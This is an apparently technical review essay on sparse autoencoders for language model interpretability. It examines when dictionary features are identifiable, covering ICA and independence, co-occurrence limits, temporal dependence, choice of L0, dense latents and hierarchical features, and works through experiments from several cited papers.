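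The evidence on language model activations is less direct. Barez and colleagues warn that language model features may not be independent, which would limit classical ICA, and note that early studies found ICA no more interpretable than SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, attribute those early results to the software. ICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers with raw activations and the usual stopping rule. They obtained fits for 10 layers after dividing each activation by its length and accepting a fit once 95% of components had settled. They also fitted ICA to activations from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million per layer. The resulting components were less Gaussian than SAE directions and far less Gaussian than random ones. Annotators gave confident labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen components.

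This is good evidence for Comon's other condition, non-Gaussian values, but it is no evidence for independence, since kurtosis describes one component at a time. Readable labels are not evidence for independence either, because the algorithm returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find whether or not they are independent. Liu and Han have released their fitted components, so anyone could compute the higher-order correlations, but a high value would not resolve the ambiguity about superposition.

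### A limit on how often features coincide

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a uniqueness result that does not require independence. They use the linear model with non-negative feature values and a small fixed limit on the number of active features. Their low co-occurrence condition is

$$\max_{i \neq j} P(\text{feature } j \text{ is active} \mid \text{feature } i \text{ is active}) \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}},$$

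where $m$ is the number of features. The feature directions must also be nearly perpendicular, and no feature may be too weak on average when it is active. The dictionary is then unique, up to a small error, among all dictionaries that meet the same conditions. Nobody needs to know $m$ in advance, because any larger dictionary that fits can only split the true features into pieces.

How often features occur together matters because it affects how well averaging can recover a feature's direction. Suppose we average all the activations in which "mentions a dog" is active. They all contain the dog direction. Another feature that is present in 1% of them adds only about 1% of its usual strength to the average, but a feature present in half of them adds about half, which moves the average well away from the dog direction.

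With 65,536 features, a common size for an SAE dictionary, the limit is 1/256, or about 0.4%.

| Features | Largest chance of one given another | Compared with 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| All independent, each active on 0.1% of tokens | 0.001 | A quarter |
| The same, but one pair coincides ten times as often as chance | 0.01 | 2.6 times |
| All independent, one of them active on 10% of tokens | 0.1 | 26 times |
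| A broad feature that is active whenever a narrower one is | 1 | 256 times |

The features in the third row are independent but still violate the condition. If a feature is active on 10% of all tokens and is independent of the others, it is also active on 10% of the tokens where any other feature is active. The condition limits how much features are active together, even by chance, so it doesn't test independence. Comon's theorem could still apply where this theorem does not.

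The condition is also strict because it takes the maximum over about 4.3 billion ordered pairs, so one bad pair breaks it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, so the theorem does not apply if even one dense latent matches a real feature. It also does not apply if one feature always accompanies another. In both cases the theorem guarantees nothing about the remaining features, though many of them may be perfectly recoverable.

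Chen and colleagues tested the limit on planted features. They used 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three active at a time, so the limit was 1/16, or 6.25%. If the active features are chosen at random, any one feature accompanies another only 0.8% of the time. They trained SAEs of 2,048 latents using their own method, which adjusts each latent's bias until the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs (1% here). They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more with it. The share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/16. A distinct group of latents aligned closely with features when co-occurrence was below the limit, but this group was gone at the limit.

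The agreement with theory is striking, but the experiment tested only $m = 256$ features. At that size, limits of $1/\sqrt{m}$, $16/m$ and a constant 6.25% are all equal, so the experiment supports a threshold but doesn't show how it changes with the number of features. This matters for language models, where a constant limit would be 16 times looser than 1/256. The last two rows of the table would violate even the constant limit.

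The experiment also shows only where this training method fails. Another method might recover features that coincide more often.

### How often latents coincide in real models

The usual measure of co-occurrence between SAE latents is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables:

$$\varphi = \frac{P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)}{\sqrt{P(i)(1-P(i))\,P(j)(1-P(j))}}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share on which latents $i$ and $j$ are both active. Independent latents have a $\varphi$ of 0, and latents that are always active together have a $\varphi$ of 1.

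*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) measured $\varphi$ for all of the roughly 209 million pairs of latents in an SAE on GPT-2 large, over 35 million tokens. The SAE had 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64. The average absolute value of $\varphi$ was 0.0023. Four other SAEs gave about 0.0022, with almost no variation.

For sparse latents, $\varphi$ can be this close to zero even when the latents are far from independent. The average latent in this SAE is active on 64/20,480, or 0.31%, of tokens. If two such latents are never active together, which is about the strongest negative dependence they can have, $\varphi$ is only −0.0031. A $\varphi$ of +0.0023 means that when one latent is active, the other's chance of being active rises from 0.31% to 0.54%, or 1.7 times. An average of 0.0023 could therefore reflect a great deal of dependence across the latents, or a small number of strongly linked pairs among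 millions of nearly independent ones. The average alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

Some of the 0.0023 is sampling error. With 35 million independently drawn tokens, independent latents would still give an average of about 0.0001. The actual sampling error is larger because neighbouring tokens resemble each other.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most SAE latents are independent, but a small fraction form clusters whose members co-occur more often than chance predicts. One cluster has a latent for each day of the week and another whose activity depends on whether the token begins with a space. Clusters were smaller and rarer in wider SAEs, so *Compositionality and Ambiguity* suggests that they are a phenomenon of small SAEs with coarse latents.

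Even if that is right about latents, it doesn't show that the model's features are independent. If the L0 stays the same while the dictionary grows, each latent is active on fewer tokens on average, so two latents are less likely to be active together by chance. A wider SAE can also replace a general latent with several narrow ones that never overlap. An SAE can also represent features that always coincide with latents that are never active together, as with the latents for dogs and for all other animals.

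The SAE's training objective also affects co-occurrence. Levinson added a penalty for latent directions that a second, smaller SAE could easily rebuild from a shared set of directions. The average size of $\varphi$ fell by 7.5%, while the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The language model was the same, so at least this part of the co-occurrence came from the SAE. The penalised SAE also had separate latents for two senses of "too", as in "too hot" and "me too", where the ordinary SAE had only one latent for the word.

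Latents that are often active together tend to have similar directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped latents by co-occurrence and tried to predict each latent's group from its direction alone, using random directions as a control. Of the co-occurrence measures it compared, $\varphi$ matched the geometry best. If features behave the same way, the pairs that co-occur most often also have the most similar directions, so the same pair may depart from both statistical independence and well-separated directions. But the SAE itself could produce some of this pattern, because two latents with similar encoder weights respond to the same activations and will often be active together even if only one of the corresponding features is present.

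### Direct and indirect dependence

A raw co-occurrence count also combines co-occurrences that have different causes. For example, French text might activate one latent for accented letters and another for the word "le". The two would coincide far more often than by chance, even if they were independent within French text.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) separates these cases with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each latent gets a value $s_i$ of +1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the probability $p(s)$ of a whole pattern is given by

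$$\log p(s) = \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \text{constant}.$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the dependence between latents $i$ and $j$ that remains after controlling for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. In the French example, a latent for French text would explain most of the dependence between the other two.

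On an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, strong couplings linked latents into recognisable groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had looked for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. In a smaller comparison, with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings and conditional co-activation both separated the three subjects cleanly. Similarity between latent directions and ordinary correlation between latent values did not. Nine latents are too few to say much about the methods in general, but the couplings show that some dependence remains after removing indirect links through other latents.

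The negative couplings are a bigger problem than the positive ones for inferring independence from low co-occurrence. Latents that cover different ranges of one continuous quantity, such as the year, exclude each other, so if one is active, most of the others are not. These latents easily meet a limit on how often latents are active together, even though they are dependent.

The couplings are between latents, and the underlying features may be arranged differently. If the model represents the year as a single feature with several dimensions, the mutual exclusion comes from how the SAE divides that feature. Whether features can have more than one dimension is a separate condition.

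### Dependence that comes from the text

Some co-occurrence reflects the choice of documents. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to record which of 65,536 latents were active anywhere in each document. They scored pairs with normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that appear only together. They kept only pairs whose labels had little in common, to skip obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet".

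In 5,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software. They co-occurred in discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites and one of the Pile's main sources. Biographical latents co-occurred with latents for category labels, because Wikipedia articles contain both. In a set of internet comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion.

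Jiang and colleagues also planted correlations to check the method. They added ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, to 990 texts from the Pile, and the method recovered the planted correlations. A language model given the same documents found them in only some of the shuffled orders.

Document-level links show that dependence between features is a property of the model and the text collection together. A researcher who trains an SAE on Wikipedia alone, or on a mixture without Stack Exchange, will find different dependencies in the same language model. The links do not show that two features are active on the same token, since one latent may be active in a question's first line and the other in a code sample much later.

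Balancing the text so that concepts occur independently is not enough to give an SAE latents that act separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested SAEs on known concepts with increasing correlations between them, including a case with a uniform distribution of concepts. Even in that case, changing one latent's value generally affected many concepts in the model's output.

### Dependence between positions in a text

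Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs have a further assumption of independence built into them. Training minimises a sum over tokens of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty $R$. Statisticians can read such a sum as the negative logarithm of a probability, where the penalty expresses a prior belief about the codes. A sum of separate penalties then becomes a product:

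$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the list of all latent values at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this prior, the codes at different positions are independent and have the same distribution, so the number of active latents should follow the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues compared this prior with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways.

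The first measurement was autocorrelation, the cosine similarity between each token's activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier, which changed with position in the text. It was compared with a stationary surrogate, which had the same average similarity at each distance but no change with position. The real pattern differed visibly from the surrogate's, so the activations are non-stationary, meaning their statistics change along the text. This comparison doesn't test independence, because the surrogate keeps the average dependence between tokens.

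Next, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position. They took activations at position $t$ from many texts, scaled them to length 1 and computed

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } (x \cdot x')^2 \text{ over pairs from different texts}}.$$

If the activations are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d(t)$ is about $k$. The estimate rose steadily with position. When the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, it stayed nearly constant.

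They interpret the rise as growth in the number of concepts needed to explain an activation. The measurement doesn't establish this, because $d(t)$ describes how activations vary between texts and gives little information about how many features a single activation contains. If every activation contained exactly one of 100 equally common features with perpendicular directions, $d(t)$ would still be 100. Activations at early tokens may look alike because those tokens have little context, while later ones reflect the different subjects of their texts. $d(t)$ also depends on any direction that all texts share. If that direction holds half of the squared length of each activation, $d(t)$ cannot exceed 4, and it would rise if the direction became weaker, even with no new concepts.

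Finally, they measured how much of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the preceding activations in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, the share reached 80%. Some of this is due to chance, since 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22% of the variance. Activations from an unrelated text would capture more than 22% if most activations vary along the same few hundred directions.

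*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows how to separate these contributions in images. It tested whether a patch's true neighbours explain its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. They did, so position matters beyond the general content of the image. The equivalent test for text would compare neighbouring tokens with tokens from elsewhere in the same document and with tokens from other documents.

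None of these reservations makes the prior plausible. Words in a text depend on earlier words, and it would be surprising if activations did not also depend on earlier activations.

### A method that uses the context

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis. It uses an attention mechanism like those in language models to predict part of each activation from earlier tokens, and a sparse remainder represents what is new. Only the remainder has to be independent over time.

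The method reconstructs activations about as well as ordinary SAEs of the same generation. Its normalised error on stories was 0.139, against 0.152 for the best SAE. The two tied on web text at 0.139, and the SAE was slightly better on code, at 0.149 against 0.152. The codes differ more in what they represent. The researchers split activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and compared the pattern of similarities in each part with the pattern in the codes, where a score of 1 means the patterns are the same. The predicted codes scored 0.75 with the slow part, while SAE codes scored 0.35 to 0.37. On 50 artificial stories with clear events, the predicted codes were much more similar within an event than between events, while SAE codes mostly grouped tokens by word.

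They also tried garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" looks like a noun at first but is the verb. The predicted codes linked the words according to the correct reading, while SAE codes tended to follow the misleading one.

These results show that slowly changing context is hard to see in SAE codes. They are weaker evidence that the method has found the right features, because its predicted part is an average over earlier tokens and would change slowly whatever directions the dictionary contained.

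### Whether dependence over time prevents recovery

The features can still be recoverable even though the prior conflicts with the data. Shuffling all the tokens in the training set after the language model has computed their activations removes the dependence between neighbours but leaves the collection of activations unchanged. The SAE's loss for any given dictionary and codes is also unchanged, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* proves for image patches. If the original collection had a unique sparse decomposition, the shuffled one has the same decomposition.

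Hillar and Sommer's theorem and Garfinkle and Hillar's also concern which supports occur, regardless of order. Comon's theorem concerns the joint distribution of feature values on one token. A feature does not violate any of these conditions just by staying on for a whole French document. However, because of dependence over time, a thousand consecutive tokens contain less information than a thousand tokens from different texts, so a training set must be larger or more varied to show the same range of supports.

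Lubana and colleagues do prove one result about how SAEs can break up structure. If activations near some point vary in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must use different sets of active latents for activations that are close together. But this follows from the geometry of the activations and the limit on active latents, so it would still hold if the activations were shuffled. Their argument involves time only in the claim that context increases the number of dimensions, and the estimate $d(t)$ does not establish that claim for single activations.

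Non-stationarity can even make recovery easier. No method can separate two independent Gaussian features with perpendicular directions if their variances are equal and constant. Suppose instead that the first has variance 1 in stories and 4 in code, while the second has variance 4 in stories and 1 in code. With equal amounts of each kind of text, both features have an overall variance of 2.5, so PCA on the pooled data finds no preferred direction. But within either kind of text, the activations form an ellipse with its axes along the two feature directions.

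The argument also works when the directions are not perpendicular. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the covariance matrices of the activations in the two kinds of text, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be diagonal matrices holding the feature variances. If the dictionary $A$ is square and invertible, and the features are uncorrelated within each kind of text, then

$$C_1 = A D_1 A^\top, \quad C_2 = A D_2 A^\top, \quad\text{so}\quad C_1 C_2^{-1} A = A\, D_1 D_2^{-1}.$$

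The columns of $A$ are therefore the eigenvectors of $C_1 C_2^{-1}$, which we can compute from the activations. They are unique up to order and scale as long as no two features have the same ratio of variances. In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka extended the use of non-stationarity to nonlinear mixtures by training a classifier to predict which segment of a signal each data point came from.

These methods replace the requirement that feature values be non-Gaussian, which sparse features already meet. They still require features to be uncorrelated or independent within each segment, so they would not separate a broad feature from a narrower one that never occurs without it. The matrix argument also requires as many dimensions as features, which superposition rules out. An ordinary SAE cannot benefit from any of this because its loss does not depend on which text a token came from or its position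 there.

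## Is each activation built from only a few features?

Researchers who call activations sparse may mean that few features are active on each token, that each feature is active on few tokens, or that every token has about the same number of active features. Recovery methods rely on different versions of the claim. The sparse-coding theorems require few active features per token. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, they could allow at most 1,152. Varimax requires each factor to be active rarely enough that its distribution has heavy tails. A TopK SAE gives every token the same number of active latents, which suits the activations only if the number of active features hardly varies between tokens.

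The average number of active features per token is the sum of the features' frequencies, so an activation can contain many features even if each one is rare. If a model had a million features, each active on 1% of tokens, an average token would contain 10,000 of them. Conversely, a token can have only 20 active features out of a million even if one of those 20 is active on every token. The number of active features can also vary widely around a low average. If features switch on independently and the average is 50, the standard deviation is at most about 7, but it could be much larger if features activate in groups, for example because a passage of code activates many at once.

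### An early attempt to count active features

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) tried to estimate the number of active features directly. They learned a dictionary with the usual L1 penalty but computed the codes with an iterative algorithm instead of an SAE encoder. The algorithm finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats until no direction matches well enough.

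Simply counting the non-zero values gave too high a number on synthetic data. The final value of the loss was no use for comparing models, because it changes when all activations are rescaled. Two other measures worked better. The average coefficient norm is

$$S = \frac{\text{average over tokens of } \sum_i z_i}{\text{average over tokens of } \max_i z_i}.$$

If all active features have the same strength, $S$ is the average number of active features per token. Weak features count for less, so a dataset in which every token has features of strength 1, 1 and 0.2 scores 2.2. The second measure, the normalised loss, adds a penalty for the part of the activation that the code fails to reconstruct.

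Deng and colleagues tested the measures on synthetic activations with 256 entries, built from 1,024 random directions plus noise. Both measures followed the correct value up to about 20 and then levelled off, so a reading of 5 is informative, but a reading of 20 could come from much denser data.

They also tried three datasets with no sparse features: a round Gaussian cloud, a round cloud with very heavy tails, and a dataset in which every entry was +1 or −1. Both measures distinguished all three from the sparse data. The heavy-tailed cloud is an especially useful control because a test based on kurtosis would mistake it for sparse data.

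Deng and colleagues first tested language models on their token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The embeddings of GPT-2 and several other small models had a far lower normalised loss than a Gaussian cloud. Models with longer embeddings had more active features, but the number grew more slowly than the length. They then measured every layer of four small versions of BERT, an older Google model, on Wikipedia abstracts. The embeddings were generally the sparsest, and activations became denser in the middle layers and sparser again in the last ones, perhaps because the last layers keep only the information used for prediction.

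The comparison rules out only a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. If embeddings vary mainly along a small number of directions, a sparse-coding algorithm can rebuild them from fewer dictionary entries even if they are Gaussian along those directions. A Gaussian with the same covariances as the embeddings would have been a stricter control. The estimated counts also depend on the assumption that the activations fit the sparse linear model, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge.

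### Latents that are active on many tokens

Even SAEs with a low average L0 have some latents that are active much of the time. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes latents that are active on more than 90% of tokens. Such latents might be a by-product of training, or they might reflect features of the language model that are active that often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues investigated which explanation is right, mostly using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

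They first found that dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. For each latent, they looked for a partner whose encoder weights and decoder direction were both nearly opposite, and multiplied the two cosine similarities. An exactly opposite pair scores 1 (−1 × −1). Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

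The likely reason is that an SAE needs two latents to represent a variable that can be positive or negative, so the variable is non-zero more often than either latent is active. If one latent is active on 40% of tokens and its opposite on 45%, the variable is non-zero on up to 85%.

Sun and colleagues then trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the model's last, and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They removed this subspace from all the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The SAE trained without the dense subspace had almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

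This experiment is evidence about the activations because the training procedure did not change. If the procedure produced dense latents from any data, it should have produced new ones in the remaining directions. The control shows that removing directions does not by itself prevent dense latents. Longer training didn't reduce their number either.

However, the experiment cannot distinguish one dense feature from many rare ones with similar directions. Suppose 100 independent features have similar directions and each is active on 1% of tokens. On about 63% of tokens, at least one of them is active, so a latent pointing along their shared direction would be dense. Removing that direction would remove the latent, just as it would if the latent represented a single dense feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind.

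The control could also have been stricter. It matched the number of latents removed, but the dense subspace probably held more of the variance. High variance probably isn't the whole explanation, because only one pair of dense latents overlapped much with the five directions of greatest variance.

### What dense latents track

If dense latents have recognisable functions, they are less likely to be accidental mixtures. Sun and colleagues identified six kinds.

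| Kind | What it tracks or does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, with a different meaning in each text | Steering along the direction moves the model's output towards that topic |
| Null space | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Removing some of them changes how uncertain the model is about the next token |
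| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected start with the same letter |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | In early layers, word class predicts activity with a score of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

It makes sense for some of these to be dense. For example, to predict when the full stop will come, a model has to track how far into the sentence each token is.

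The context-binding latents seem to have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated casino facts from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from press conferences. The researchers steered the model along this pair's directions, then asked a second language model which latent's examples the output resembled. The second model was unsure in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. Perhaps these latents mark whichever topic is current, but they could also represent something abstract that is hard to put into words.

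More than half of the dense latents fit none of the six kinds. The rest are better evidence for dense features than the retraining experiment alone, because a random mixture of rare features would be unlikely to correlate with sentence position or the next letter.

Dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, are few but account for a noticeable part of the L0. A layer-25 SAE with 16,384 latents had about 105 dense ones, since its 21 dense alphabet latents made up 20% of the total. Together, the dense latents contribute more than ten active latents on an average token. The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. Deng and colleagues found that BERT's activations became sparser towards the end. Both findings can hold because the models differ, and because a layer can have more dense features while having fewer active features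 overall.

### What an always-active feature does to recovery

Fifty features that were active on every token would still leave room for many more within Gemma's limit of 1,152. But even one such feature breaks the requirement of varied supports for all the others, because it belongs to every support. Suppose feature $D$ is always active and has direction $d$. For any number $c$,

$$z_1 a_1 + z_D\, d = z_1 (a_1 + c\,d) + (z_D - c\,z_1)\, d.$$

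The right-hand side normally has as many non-zero values as the left, so sparsity determines the direction of feature 1 only up to an added multiple of $d$. Independence could identify the correct direction, because if $z_D$ is independent of $z_1$, then $z_D - c\,z_1$ is not independent of $z_1$.

The ambiguity disappears in principle if $D$ is sometimes inactive when feature 1 is active. On those tokens, the wrong version needs two non-zero values where the correct one needs only one. But if $D$ is active on 99% of tokens, few tokens show this difference.

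Dense latents can also mix several dense features. Sun and colleagues warn that these latents may span the right subspace without pointing along the true features, because almost any set of directions in that subspace would reconstruct the activations there with about the same number of active latents. If the values of two dense features are close to Gaussian, ICA will also struggle to separate them.

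### Why too low an L0 produces wrong directions

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that training can favour the wrong directions if an SAE's L0 is below the true average number of active features. Researchers usually train SAEs at several L0 values and plot reconstruction error against L0, as though any low value were equally valid.

Their simplest example has two features with perpendicular directions of length 1, each with value 1 when active. Feature 1 is active alone on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The true L0 is therefore 1.2, but the SAE can use only one latent per token. The table compares the squared error for a latent along feature 1 with the error for a latent along a mixture of 0.6 parts feature 1 and 0.4 parts feature 2.

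| Token contains | Latent along feature 1 | Latent along the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only (40%) | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features (40%) | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixture does slightly worse when feature 1 is alone and much better when both are active. The averages would be the same if the last 20% of tokens contained feature 2 alone, because a second latent along feature 2 would reconstruct those tokens perfectly. Unlike the earlier example with the L1 penalty, this one has no penalty, so the reconstruction error alone favours the wrong answer.

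Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs on five planted features with perpendicular directions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average (a true L0 of 2), and one was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the feature correlated with them. When the correlations were negative, the latents gained a negative component instead. For example, a latent for French poetry might gain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

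The SAE with the right L0 recovers the dictionary from these activations. When the L0 limit is too low, the failure comes from the training objective rather than the optimiser, because the optimiser started at the correct dictionary and found a lower loss elsewhere.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows. Their proof does not require the features to be correlated, but in the five-feature experiment, uncorrelated features did not mix. A likely explanation for this discrepancy is that the SAE in the proof has no bias terms. A decoder bias can supply the average contribution of the features that the SAE leaves out, and mixing then helps only where one feature predicts another.

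In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 distorted every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, so a researcher comparing the two on reconstruction would reject the true dictionary. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still found the features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered.

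### Detecting a wrong L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. The test averages the size of this similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latent directions $w_i$:

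$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

With the 50 planted features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. The reasoning assumes that the true directions are almost perpendicular. If related features have similar directions, the correct dictionary may have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than an incorrect one.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks peaked near the same L0. Most of the open SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, had an L0 below 100.

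The sharp rise at low L0 is good evidence that many SAEs use too few latents, but the figure of 200 is less certain. On layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

Sparse probing is also an imperfect check. Chanin later tested it on 35 SAEs trained on data with planted features, so the true features were known. The rank correlation between probing scores with 16 latents and the accuracy of the SAEs' directions was 0.87 for concepts that combined two or three features, but only 0.49 for single features. A probe is fitted with its own threshold, so it does not penalise a latent for being active too often. In the same data, directions stayed accurate at high L0, but most SAE designs became worse at detecting when a feature was present. Good probing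 results at an L0 of 200 are therefore stronger evidence that the latents' directions are accurate than that the latents are active on the right tokens.

There may be no L0 at which every latent is right. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried L0 values from 15 to 45 on planted features with a true L0 of 34, using fewer latents than features. At higher values, latents missed fewer occurrences of each feature but produced more false alarms, and no setting came close to avoiding both errors.

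A large L0 can also make latents less consistent across paraphrases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents stayed active when a text was paraphrased. The share of rare latents that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. With a larger $k$, more latents were close to the cutoff for selection, where a small change in wording could push them out. Some of the fall may reflect which latents the test counted, since a larger $k$ adds weakly active latents that a smaller one would have excluded. A paraphrase can also remove a feature that depends on wording.

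If the number of active features, like the number of active latents, is roughly 200, it is well below the limit of 1,152 for Gemma-2-2B, so a unique dictionary is still possible. But 200 is about four times the point where the guarantee for Spielman and colleagues' algorithm stops, which is roughly the square root of 2,304, or 48, even in the simpler case without superposition. Some methods might therefore fail to find the features even if the dictionary is unique.

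### Whether one true L0 exists

The number of active features may vary between tokens, but it has an average over any given collection of texts. In the experiments with planted features, "true L0" means this average. This average would change with the texts, and the best L0 for an SAE also depends on the size of its dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features.

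A TopK SAE can use the wrong number of latents on every token even when $k$ equals the average number of active features. Suppose half of all tokens have 10 active features and the other half have 50. With $k = 30$, the SAE uses 20 latents too many on the simple tokens and 20 too few on the complex ones, where it can reduce its error by mixing features. BatchTopK could in principle use 10 latents on the simple tokens and 50 on the complex ones. But after training, it applies one cutoff to every latent, which may be too high for features that are usually weak and too low for those that are usually strong.

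Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this problem on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They projected activations onto the latent directions, which should give a narrow spread around zero if there is little mixing. At an L0 of 750, the spread around zero was narrower than at 200, but a large group of projections was strong. They suspect that 750 is too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better on sparse probing at high L0.

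It is harder to establish whether the number of features varies between tokens. Lubana and colleagues' finding that intrinsic dimension grows along a text suggests that it might, but that measurement describes variation between texts. Some newer SAEs choose the number of latents separately for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) predicts the complexity of the text from the activation and allows more latents for more complex text. The link between complexity and the number of latents is built in, so it is not evidence about features. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many latents to use, and the number closely follows the complexity of the text. This is better evidence, although the SAE learns whatever number lowers its training loss, which may not be the number of features present.

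*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) starts from the activation's length instead. If all feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the activation's squared length equals the sum of the squared feature values. An SAE can then add latents until their squared values sum to the activation's squared length. The proof allows a small overlap $\varepsilon$ between directions, but its upper bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(h-1)$, where $h$ is the number of features. With 65,536 features, that limit is about 0.000015, less than a thousandth of the typical overlap between random directions in Gemma's activation space. The approximation may still work on average, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. But even an exact sum would not give the number of features, since one feature with a value of 10 contributes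 as much as 100 features with a value of 1.

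## Features that occur only alongside broader ones

If a model has one feature for commas and another for punctuation, the comma feature is never active without the punctuation feature, because every comma is a punctuation mark. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls such a pair a hierarchy. The parent (punctuation) is active whenever the child (comma) is, but can also be active without it. In the extreme case, a feature that is active on every token is a parent of all the others.

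Hierarchies break Garfinkle and Hillar's requirement that the supports containing a feature share only that feature. A child feature cannot meet this requirement because every support that contains it also contains its parent, though the parent can meet it by appearing with varied other features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses a probabilistic version with two parts. For any given feature, two randomly drawn codes must sometimes share that feature and nothing else. For any two features, a code containing one must also sometimes share nothing with a code containing the other. A parent and child violate both parts because any code containing the child shares the parent with every code containing the parent.

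Factor analysis has the same problem. *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) describes two hidden factors that influence a set of measured variables, such as answers to test questions. If half the variables depend only on factor 1 and the other half depend on both factors, factor 2 is not identifiable, even with infinitely many variables.

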